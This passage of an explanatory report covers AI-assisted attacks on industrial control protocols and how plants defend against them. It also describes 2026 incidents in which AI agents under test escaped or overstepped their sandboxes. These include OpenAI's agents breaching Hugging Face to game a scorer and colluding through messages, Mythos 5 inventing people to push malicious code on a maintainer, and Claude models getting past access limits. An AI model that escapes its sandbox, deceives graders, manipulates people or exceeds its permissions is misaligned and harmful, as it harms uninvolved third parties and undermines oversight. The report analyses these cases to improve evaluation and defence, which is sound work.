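An earlier case followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Most of the group's tools were open source. Claude also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check its work. Such errors would also cause problems in protocol inference.

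In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

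The NCSC's phrase "not novel" does not rule out protocol inference, because reverse engineering is an old method. An attacker could have used an agent to learn an obscure protocol. But good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, which suggests that not many depended on a rare technical insight. The FBI's warning shows that infrastructure is under attack, but the attackers could be using only known flaws and existing libraries, as they did with the Siemens controllers.

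### How much of a barrier is the protocol?

Some of the disagreement disappears once the equipment is specified. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a plant's network, a 10% chance of working out the controller's protocol, and a 10% chance of learning enough about the process to cause the intended damage. If success requires all three and the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds about once in 500 attempts. An agent that raises the middle figure to 90% makes that about once in 56, which is nine times as often. But if a free library already exists, the middle figure was close to 100% to begin with, and inference adds almost nothing. (The figures are invented, and real chances are unlikely to be independent.)

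For widely used equipment, then, the evidence better supports the view that access and process knowledge matter more. The Siemens attackers had a library, and the Monterrey attacker never got far enough to need one. Many industrial protocols also lack authentication, so a controller may execute any correctly formatted command from anyone who can reach it. When the format of such a protocol is public, the main defence is to keep attackers from reaching the controller.

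The argument that inference is a real danger applies to other products. Cary and Cebul cite an estimate that ten companies held 67% of the factory automation market in 2019, which leaves a third for many smaller makers. Their products are less likely to have free libraries, and until now few attackers would have spent weeks on a controller that only a handful of plants use. With agents, owners of webcams and light bulbs can already do such work with little effort. Agents would probably reduce the work for industrial controllers too, although an attacker would still have to obtain the controller or its software.

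Observed attacks can't show whether unfamiliar protocols deter attackers. If they do, most attackers will choose targets without them, and investigators will find very few attacks that involved protocol inference. But investigators will also find very few if the protocols hardly matter. The Saudi attack shows that a capable group will infer a protocol when it wants a particular target, but one case doesn't show how many other groups gave up.

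Once an attacker has recovered a protocol, that knowledge applies to every device that uses the protocol, and the attacker can share it as a program. Knowledge of a plant's process, however, has to be collected again at each site because, as Cary and Cebul point out, two factories that make the same product can have very different control systems. An agent that recovered one obscure protocol could therefore expose many sites to attackers, though each attacker would still have most of the work to do.

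Some kinds of damage need much less of that work. Cary and Cebul note that ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, may require only access to the network. The malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv had to affect electrical equipment, but its makers filled gaps in their knowledge of the grid by programming it to guess device names. The blackout lasted a few hours and caused no lasting damage. An attacker satisfied with a similar result has less to learn about the rest of the system, so the protocol makes up a larger share of what they still need to learn.

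## Incidents in which tested agents exceeded their limits

The attackers in the Siemens and Monterrey cases chose their own targets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI and AISI were testing attacked organisations and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they found a way out. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so they could reach real people without escaping. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, objects in Scientific American to treating such incidents as the same, because the failures were different. In his view, what they had in common was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

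The difference also affects what we can learn about protocols from the incidents. To escape, an agent has to discover something about the systems that confine it, while an agent with open access may only need to misuse websites it already knows.

### OpenAI's closed test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents found unintended uses for this service, including exchanging messages with one another, and then found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. From there they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

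| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and at about this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails, and responders discover that agents have taken administrator control of it |
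| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

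OpenAI staff saw part of the problem in May, in June and again in early July, and OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The people who responded to the July failure did not realize that agents had been exchanging messages for weeks. More alerts alone would not have helped much in June, because responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and let it continue.

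The agents got around the July repairs in only about a day. Earlier training may have helped. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while agents were already using the service to communicate and reach the internet, so it may have learned that such a service was worth exploring.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

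### What the agents were after

In its first statement in July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but they were concerned that the scorer would reject answers obtained in this way.

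OpenAI's August summary is largely consistent with this account. Some agents had read the published paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

The agents tried to infer the rules of a system they could not inspect, and they got them wrong. They relied on a public version that differed from the one in use, much as an attacker might study a controller whose software is older than the target's. Many agents kept working on the problem days after they had the correct answer. So a group of agents can be very good at finding flaws and still hold a false belief about the system, especially if it never gets a reply that would correct it.

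Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left without taking part. Others hesitated, then continued when another agent told them to go ahead, although that agent had no authority to approve anything.

### Probing that training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had increasingly probed their tools and infrastructure during one of the training runs that produced the research model, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some of these attempts solved the task and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

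One of the examples resembles protocol inference. An agent had to recreate a software library it could not see. It could send inputs to the library and observe the outputs, which is how an L* learner studies a device. The agent instead found a way to access the library itself, copied it, and received a high reward. This is a serious problem for anyone measuring inference, because the agent would have appeared to have learned the library's behaviour from its outputs.

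In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gained full control of it, and changed the time there. A person would probably have reported that the task was impossible.

Impossible or nearly impossible tasks also mattered in the July incident. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up in their messages as a solved one.

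This doesn't prove that impossible tasks alone cause agents to break rules. Agents spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI also found that the more reasoning it allowed an agent, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and join the exchange of messages. A hard task therefore gives an agent both a reason to look elsewhere for a solution and more time to do so. Whichever matters more, an evaluator can both remove broken tasks and limit the time.

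The incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that accompany its products. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how clearly the agents were told the limits of the test.

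### Tests that were online by mistake

Agents can also leave a test environment because it was not properly isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

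These models did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. They had also received false information about where they were, which makes their behaviour easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three cases and the AISI incident only partly to security mistakes. It also cites the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow task and their "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning toward a conclusion that let them continue.

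Anthropic had trouble determining which of its tests had been online. It first searched about 141,000 evaluation records and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access. Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity. The size of the final search is reassuring, although Claude belongs to the same family as the models it was reviewing.

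According to Scientific American, Meta has also disclosed that a testing error put one of its models online and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

### AISI's open test

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in total. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and let them download tools, as a human attacker could, and it had the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

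According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

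Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in about a fifth of its runs. That figure is less precise than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. One agent also took most of the actions that exceeded limits, in a sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Another person suspected the code was harmful and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup. Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge in every run that included unsanctioned behaviour,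 according to Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

AISI says the incident was "not a case of a model escaping" its sandbox. The agents explored the test environment, but none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. The incident suggests that an agent may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. It is weak evidence about sandbox escape, because an agent that can post on a public website needs no special skill to bother its users.

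AISI's design made this more likely. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and an alert about unusual data transfers exposed it on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions during the test.

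### Did the model know that its targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a belief that these people were characters explained the attack.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer. A separate program without internet access simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached a real person.

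With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

If someone had asked Mythos 5 during the real incident, it might well have said that the maintainer was simulated. But correcting that belief did not stop the attack, so the belief can't have been the main cause. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

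The obvious weakness of the replays is that a model may have detected that they were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. Opus 5.5 did not attack, but they think this may be partly because it identified the scenario as a possible test. A model that detects a test could therefore look worse or better than it would in real use.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

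An agent learning an industrial protocol would be dangerous if it tended to assume that its surroundings were simulated. A Modbus server program with no machinery attached can return exactly the same replies as a controller that runs a pump, so the agent could not tell them apart from the messages alone. If it assumed the controller was simulated, it might send a write command to find out what a register does. The evaluator has to make sure that the equipment is safe to experiment on, because the agent may have no reliable way of knowing.

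### Smaller actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases from the company's tests and daily work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around requirements for a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

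Anthropic judges that these actions had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four earlier incidents, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The cases show that an agent can exceed its limits even without being given an impossible hacking challenge. When a page or tool rejected a request, Claude sometimes looked for a version that would succeed. People who reverse engineer protocols do much the same thing. This is the right approach on their own devices, but on someone else's website, a rejected request may mean that the owner does not permit the access.

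### How much of this was protocol inference?

In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that the incident shows advanced models can find new ways to attack real systems without access to their source code. The agents had to learn how these systems behaved by using them. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

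But the models had probably read a great deal about most of this software during training. The internal service at OpenAI was a commercial product, Hugging Face documents the interfaces that its users call, and AISI's agents used ordinary public websites. The agents found undocumented behaviour in documented systems. An outsider facing an unpublished controller protocol must first work out how to send a valid message, and none of the reports describes an agent recovering a binary message format from scratch.

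In these incidents, OpenAI's agents tried things that neither the service's developer nor OpenAI had expected, and they shared what worked. A learner relying on conventions might miss a vendor's unusual commands, but with hundreds of agents exploring at once, a few odd ideas may be enough to find them. An agent working alone on a single controller would have far fewer attempts, and each could trigger an alarm or disturb the equipment.

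The agents also created a small protocol of their own. OpenAI's technical report says that they developed rules for sorting messages, addressing them to particular agents and resolving conflicts. Agents that arrived later found the messages and joined in, so they must have learned at least some of these rules without a specification. The rules were very easy to infer because the messages contained readable words and many of the writers were copies of the same model. A pump controller's protocol would probably be harder to infer, since its designers did not write its messages for a language model to understand.

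To find direct evidence of how well agents infer undocumented interfaces, an investigator would have to search the agents' records for services that had no public description and check what the agents learned about them. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, mostly from one week in July, but they used them to study the agents' cooperation and motives.

### Designing a test that can reach real systems

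AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access for each test. Access was previously standard in its cyber tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for older models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is also adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations, so that an agent can reach little beyond what it needs.

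In OpenAI's incident, the agents had no direct internet connection but could reach a service that had one, which shows why blocking direct access is not enough. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk tests to have even an indirect route to the internet, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can use. It also runs untrusted code behind two separate layers of network controls, so that if one fails, the other should still block access.

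Anyone testing protocol inference would have to apply the same principle to the test equipment. A bench with one controller may also hold a computer that records traffic, a licence server for the vendor's software and a gateway to the office network. An agent whose task is to explore unfamiliar interfaces may explore all of them. Any device that the evaluator has left connected to something outside is part of the boundary and needs the same protection as the sandbox itself.

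AISI and OpenAI have both begun monitoring agents as they work. OpenAI's system also examines a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. It is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this case in detail when it tested the system on it.

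A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also miss the behaviour it is meant to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model had given a false justification for it. A monitor that checks network destinations against a list of permitted ones doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, but it would miss misuse of a permitted service, so an evaluator needs both kinds of monitor.

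Evaluators also need to check that each task has a solution within the rules. AISI is adding such checks, and OpenAI is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. The hardest tasks are the most useful for measuring progress, but they are difficult to check because a task that no model has solved may still be possible. Protocol tests are easier to check because the evaluator can know the specification and confirm beforehand that the recordings and permitted probes contain enough information to recover it. If authentication makes the task impossible, the agent should be able to report this and receive credit.

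*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends that evaluators work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards, and the trials with the "DO NOT ATTACK" section support that warning. AISI (2026) likewise writes in its post on the follow-up that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

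### The argument for open tests

All these restrictions can make a model look less capable in a test than it is. Real attackers can download tools, read manuals and look up known flaws. The Siemens attackers used a public library, and the agent in Monterrey read the vendor's documentation. A test without such resources could lead a developer to release a model it wrongly believed was harmless. AISI opened its tests for this reason. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety lab Apollo Research, defends the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", though he thinks it needed purpose-built monitoring.

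The argument for open internet access is strong for tests of whole attacks but weaker for tests of protocol inference. An agent can inflate its result by finding a description of the protocol online, or a program that already implements it, without inferring anything. Evaluators who want to measure inference should therefore prevent such searches, but they should allow them when testing what an attacker could achieve.

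One compromise is to copy useful manuals and software into the sandbox. The evaluator then has to guess what the agent will need, and may leave out an obscure forum post that would have solved the problem. Supplying material on demand avoids the guessing but requires a service with some outside connection. OpenAI's package service was of this kind, and it became the route out of the sandbox. Some loss of realism is therefore hard to avoid, and no organisation has published a comparison showing how large it is.

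An open test also creates risks for people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer of the open-source project. Maehren and colleagues avoided much of this problem by querying only TLS servers whose owners had invited security testing. An evaluator could restrict an agent in the same way, with network controls that allow connections only to systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

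## Protection: what still holds when the protocol is known

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has a full description of how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Relying on the key is practical because an operator who suspects that someone has copied it can replace it, whereas the maker can't change a message format without updating every controller of that model.

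A secret format can still delay an attacker, which helps if the format changes often. Yahoo's changes to its messenger protocol sometimes kept an open-source client out for a month. An industrial controller, however, may use one format for 20 years, so even a three-month delay covers little more than 1% of its working life. If an agent can do the work in three days, that delay almost disappears.

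### An attempt to make formats harder to infer

*Specification-based Protocol Obfuscation* (Duchêne, Alata and colleagues, 2018) describes software meant to make a protocol take longer to reverse engineer. The software takes a description of a message format, chooses random changes to it, and generates the code that both ends need to write and read the altered messages.

The last five bytes of the Modbus read request, `03 00 6B 00 03`, illustrate the kinds of change. An altered client might send `01 02 00 03 E4 6B 00` instead. The function code 3 has become two bytes that add up to 3, the quantity now comes before the address, E4 is random padding, and the address's two bytes are swapped. The next request for the same data might contain `C8 3B 00 03 19 6B 00`, because C8 and 3B (200 and 59) also add up to 3 when the sum wraps to zero at 256.

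A tool that looks for a single message-type byte would fail here, because neither half of the function code reveals the type. Other changes replace the visible separators of text protocols with length fields, or rearrange a list of pairs so that all the first items come before all the second ones. If such a list can be any length, no finite state machine can describe its format, and almost all inference tools at the time were built on the assumption that one could.

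The program obfuscates each message while assembling it, so the plain message never sits in memory in one piece. This is meant to hinder an analyst who tries to get around encryption by watching the program run, so Duchêne and colleagues suggest obfuscating each message before encrypting it.

They measured the overhead on Modbus and HTTP, building each protocol 1,000 times at every setting from zero to four changes per field. The table gives averages, with code size relative to the unaltered version.

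| Protocol | Changes per field | Code size | Message size | Time to read a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 1 | 1.9 times | 30 bytes | 0.01 ms |
| Modbus | 4 | 6.4 times | 42 bytes | 0.09 ms |
| HTTP | 1 | 1.7 times | 137 bytes | 0.06 ms |
| HTTP | 4 | 5.6 times | 219 bytes | 0.79 ms |

These costs are small for an ordinary computer, although a controller with a slow processor might take longer.

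The evidence that the method works is much weaker, because it comes from a single trial with one person. Duchêne and colleagues gave a contributor to Netzob a recording of four Modbus requests and their replies. He recovered the exact format of the plain version in less than half an hour. When each field had one change applied to it, he had found nothing relevant after more than two hours. Duchêne and colleagues acknowledge that this trial is not sufficient, and they didn't compare the scores of any automatic tools.

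The expert may have recognised plain Modbus, in which case the contrast would be smaller for an unfamiliar protocol. Eight messages are also very few. With a few hundred, someone who thought to add neighbouring bytes would notice that two of them always sum to 3 in read requests. The trial used only traffic, so it didn't test the claim that the method hinders program analysis. An agent with a copy of the program could look for the instruction that does the addition.

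Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of obfuscation against a language model. The closest work is on disguised programs rather than messages. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) evaluates language models on obfuscated machine instructions, and *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* lists a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that used GPT-3.5 on obfuscated C and C++ code.

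In Kerckhoffs's terms, the chosen changes are a key that the maker builds into every copy of the program. Duchêne and colleagues recommend releasing new versions at regular intervals, which amounts to changing the key. That is feasible for a phone app that updates itself, but a plant would have to update its controllers and its operators' software together. An unusual format would also make the traffic harder for the plant's own security staff to check.

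### Why a correct command is often enough

No field in the Modbus read request shows who sent it or holds a password or an authentication tag. Designers of older industrial protocols wanted reliability and uptime, and they assumed that anyone on the network belonged there. As Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains, an intruder on such a network can issue commands, impersonate a device or alter messages in transit without detection. (OT stands for operational technology, the industry's name for computers that monitor or run physical equipment.)

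Secured versions of the main protocols exist.

| Older protocol | Secured version | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Modbus/TCP Security | Carries the messages inside TLS. Both sides prove their identity with certificates, which can also state what role the holder has |
| DNP3 | DNP3 Secure Authentication | Makes the sender of a critical command prove that it holds a secret key, without encrypting the command |
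| CIP | CIP Security | Checks identity and detects altered messages, with encryption as an option |
| OPC DA, which shares plant data between programs | OPC UA | Replaces the protocol with one that can sign messages, or sign and encrypt them |

NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued by eight agencies from seven countries in January 2026, recommends that operators use the secured versions of protocols by default and justify any use of the older ones. The secured versions depend on secret keys, so they can't stop an attacker who takes over an operator's computer that holds a key and sends properly signed commands. Roles limit the damage, since a computer with a read-only role can't write to a register.

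### Why few plants use the secured versions

In a February 2026 report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that secured versions of industrial protocols had been available for over two decades but that various barriers had prevented wide adoption, according to MeriTalk. Some secured versions are newer than that. The Modbus Organization published Modbus/TCP Security in 2018. Reliable figures on the share of plants that use secured versions are hard to find. CISA interviewed operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors, which can help explain why operators hesitate but doesn't measure how many do.

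According to Help Net Security's account of the report, cost is a primary barrier. Upgrading a component can cost as much as buying it did, and some vendors also charge for a licence. Operators often found it easier to justify spending on network separation and monitoring.

Most of the operators also found certificates hard to deploy and maintain without outside help. Operators look after the devices and security teams look after the keys and certificates, so neither group may be fully responsible for renewing the certificates. An expired certificate could cause a device to discard a critical safety message. Some operators considered ignoring expiry dates at first, which keeps the plant running but lets an old stolen certificate continue to work. Buying advice from January 2025, hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends products that raise an obvious alarm when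 a certificate expires but allow critical processes to continue.

Operators also worry about delay. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old processor may not be able to compute and check a signature in that time.

Signing messages is enough to stop forged commands, and it leaves the messages readable. Part of the resistance to secure communication comes from many operators' mistaken assumption that it means encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to diagnose. CISA recommends signing widely, encrypting sensitive items such as passwords, and starting with remote access and firmware uploads. Firmware is a sensible priority because whoever replaces it can change everything else the device does.

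The long life of equipment slows all of this down. If a plant replaces one controller in twenty each year, it will still have some old controllers after 19 years. In the meantime, it can put a gateway in front of a group of old devices to authenticate traffic from other parts of the network. An intruder already behind the gateway can still send commands freely.

### Limiting what can reach a controller

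A plant can block harmful commands even if its controllers would obey them. Suppose a reporting computer needs to read only registers 108 to 110. A firewall that understands Modbus can accept only function 3 requests for those registers from that computer. If an attacker on the computer tries to write to a register, the firewall drops the message, however well the attacker knows Modbus. NCSC recommends this "known good" approach, in which the filter allows only expected structures and values. If a computer has to write pump speeds, the filter could allow only those within a safe range.

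Encryption complicates such filtering. The firewall has to decrypt a message to see whether it is a read or a write, so an attacker who takes over the firewall can see the contents too. A plant can avoid this problem by signing its messages without encrypting them.

A one-way link is stricter. A hardware device called a data diode lets data pass in only one direction, so a plant can send readings to an outside database, but nobody outside can send commands back. This suits monitoring but not remote control. The NCSC advises against imitating a two-way connection by installing a diode in each direction and letting ordinary software process whatever arrives from outside.

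NCSC also recommends that connections start from inside the plant, and that outsiders such as vendors go through a monitored intermediate system. This would have helped against the attackers in the August advisory on Siemens controllers, who looked for devices reachable from the internet. Inside the plant, rules for individual devices can limit a sensor to communicating only with its own controller. In April, CISA (2026) and several other US government bodies published a guide to applying "zero trust" in industrial systems. Zero trust means checking identity and permission even for requests from inside the network.

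Many networks are far from this. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout analyzed 47,700 network segments and found that only 13% of those with industrial devices contained no other kinds of device. Forescout sells products for this problem, and its count may include some harmless mixtures, such as a controller and the workstation that operates it. Still, a compromised camera or office computer in the same segment as a controller may be able to send it commands without passing through a firewall. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders said they couldn't see every device connected to their networks, and they can't write access rules for devices they don't know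 about.

Industrial traffic is repetitive, which makes unusual messages easier to notice. An alert on any function code that a controller has never received before would probably catch an agent that tries codes one after another. The alert is less useful against an attacker who has learned the protocol on another copy of the device and sends one ordinary-looking write command. Staff may also switch off some alerts during maintenance, giving an intruder an opening. The NCSC therefore treats monitoring as the last line of defence and says it must not replace blocking unused commands.

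If these measures fail, the plant may have to cut its outside connections. NCSC recommends preparing and testing a plan for this. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). A plant designed to run automatically without outside connections can stay disconnected for longer.

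### Official advice on AI inside plants

An operator who installs an AI agent may give it access that an outside attacker has to work for. Nine agencies addressed this in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Their advice covers AI that operators add to their own plants, not attackers who use agents to infer protocols, but several recommendations help against both.

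The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends selected data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. OpenAI's package service showed how a useful connection can become an unintended route. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

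The agencies' advice on data is the most relevant to protocol inference. They ask operators to protect network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of the plant's control logic, because these remain valuable to attackers for a long time. A stolen engineering document may immediately show what each register measures, which the protocol doesn't reveal. The agencies also warn that a model trained on plant measurements may retain them, so an operator who gives this material to an outside AI service could expose process knowledge that an attacker would otherwise have to collect at the site.

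### Who gains more from faster inference

Defenders can also use agents to infer protocols. An operator who has recovered an undocumented format can write an allow-list or detection rules for it, search old controllers for hidden commands, or build a gateway that checks messages before they reach a device too old to have its own protections. Identifying unfamiliar traffic might help the leaders in Pogorelec's survey find out what is on their networks.

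Operators start with equipment and knowledge that an outsider mostly has to buy, steal or guess. They have the device and often the maker's software, and their engineers know what the registers measure. They can also record traffic for years, long enough to capture a command that someone uses once a year.

But the operator also needs a more accurate result than an attacker, who may need only one command that works, because a filter has to judge every message correctly. A client that reads a controller once a second sends 86,400 requests a day. If a filter based on a slightly wrong format rejects one in 10,000, it will interrupt the plant about nine times a day. The operator can start with a filter that only raises alerts, but 50 such connections would produce more than 400 false alarms a day. For very repetitive traffic, a cruder rule may work better, one that allows any request identical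 to an earlier legitimate one apart from the transaction number. The operator then needs to understand only that field.

Defenders are also slower to benefit from what they learn. An agent might find a hidden write command in an afternoon, and an attacker can use it immediately, but the maker may take months to remove it or may no longer support the product. The operator then has to isolate or replace the device.

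There is little direct evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. The SANS survey found that industrial incidents had risen 1.7 times and that detection had slowed. Those results are worrying, but they don't show how many incidents involved AI, let alone protocol inference.

Faster protocol inference probably helps attackers more than defenders, at least at first, when an obscure controller is reachable and executes any well-formed command. If the controller requires signed commands, or a firewall blocks writes from the attacker's position, knowing the format is much less useful to the attacker, but the operator can still use it to improve the filters.
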